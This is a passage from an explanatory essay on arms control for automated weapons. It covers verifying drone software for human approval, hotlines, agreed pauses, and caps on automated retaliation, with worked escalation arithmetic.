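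The first half of the argument is weak, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons without banning the science of chemistry, and inspectors have watched states destroy their declared stocks. The second half, about detection, is much stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Inspection worked better for chemical weapons because there were tanks, shells and factories to look at.

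Automated forces also have physical parts. Inspectors or satellites can count launchers and large drones, and inspectors can check whether a weapon has a radio that would let someone recall it. A state could show test records to prove that its drones break off when their time runs out. States can also check limits on how weapons are used. If a navy promises to keep armed uncrewed boats at least 20 kilometres from a rival's coast, the rival can see whether the boats stay away.

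The software is the hard part to verify. Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve each shot, and a state has 10,000 drones that comply. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the state secretly altered 5 per cent of the drones and the inspectors checked 60 at random, an afternoon's work, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This assumes that the state lets foreigners near its weapons and that the drones report their true fingerprints.

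But the result is valid only for that afternoon. The state could send all 10,000 drones a new program overnight, perhaps changing a single setting from "wait for approval" to "proceed". A government caught enriching uranium may still need months to build a bomb, which gives others time to react. A software change may take only minutes, and would probably come in a crisis, after the inspectors have left. A hand-operated switch in the firing circuit would help, because a software update can't move it, but it only suits weapons with a crew beside them.

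A state can check its own forces more easily than a rival's. Auditors can question officials, as they did in the Pentagon survey, and courts or inspectors general can demand approval logs after a strike. A log in which one officer approves 1,000 targets in an hour is strong evidence that nobody looked at them. Rivals are unlikely to see such logs in wartime, so they would largely have to trust each other's promises to keep people in the loop.

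### Rules about speed

Some rules deal with what happens after an attack, whether a person or a machine decided to fire. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline is cheap, requires no inspections and reveals no secrets. However, if automated systems exchange cyber attacks once a second, a call that takes ten minutes to arrange begins after 600 of them. A hotline can therefore help leaders stop a fight, but it can't prevent the first few minutes of one. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

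An agreed pause would take effect sooner. Two rivals could program their systems to stop attacking after ten automated replies and wait half an hour for orders. If each reply were 1.2 times as large as the last, the tenth would be only about six times the size of the first act. The pause would have to exempt interceptors. Each side could see whether the other had stopped, but it might already have been hit by the time it saw a violation.

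Limits on automatic retaliation would restrict the size of each reply. If both sides cap every automated reply at 80 per cent of the attack they detect, and both overestimate attacks by 20 per cent, each reply is 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, times the previous one. The exchange then fades slowly, and all the attacks could add up to 25 times the first. A cap of 70 per cent would reduce the total to about six times the first attack. Measuring a cyber attack and a missile on the same scale would be very difficult. A simpler rule might forbid any automated reply against a new kind of target, such as bases on land after a clash at sea.

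A government could adopt such a cap alone, but the cap would have to be tighter. If Blue caps its replies at 70 per cent and Red answers in full, with the same errors as before, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.84 × 1.2, which is just over 1, so the violence still grows slowly. At 60 per cent the figure falls to about 0.86 and the exchange dies out, provided Blue's leaders keep to the cap.

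Rivals have agreed on rules of behaviour without counting each other's weapons. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. A modern version could forbid uncrewed boats from jamming coastal radars or approaching warships at high speed, which would remove some of the triggers for automated defences. No rivals are publicly known to have agreed on an automatic pause or a cap on automated retaliation. These measures would still allow machines to fight a battle at full speed, but would make the battle more likely to stop before it became a war.
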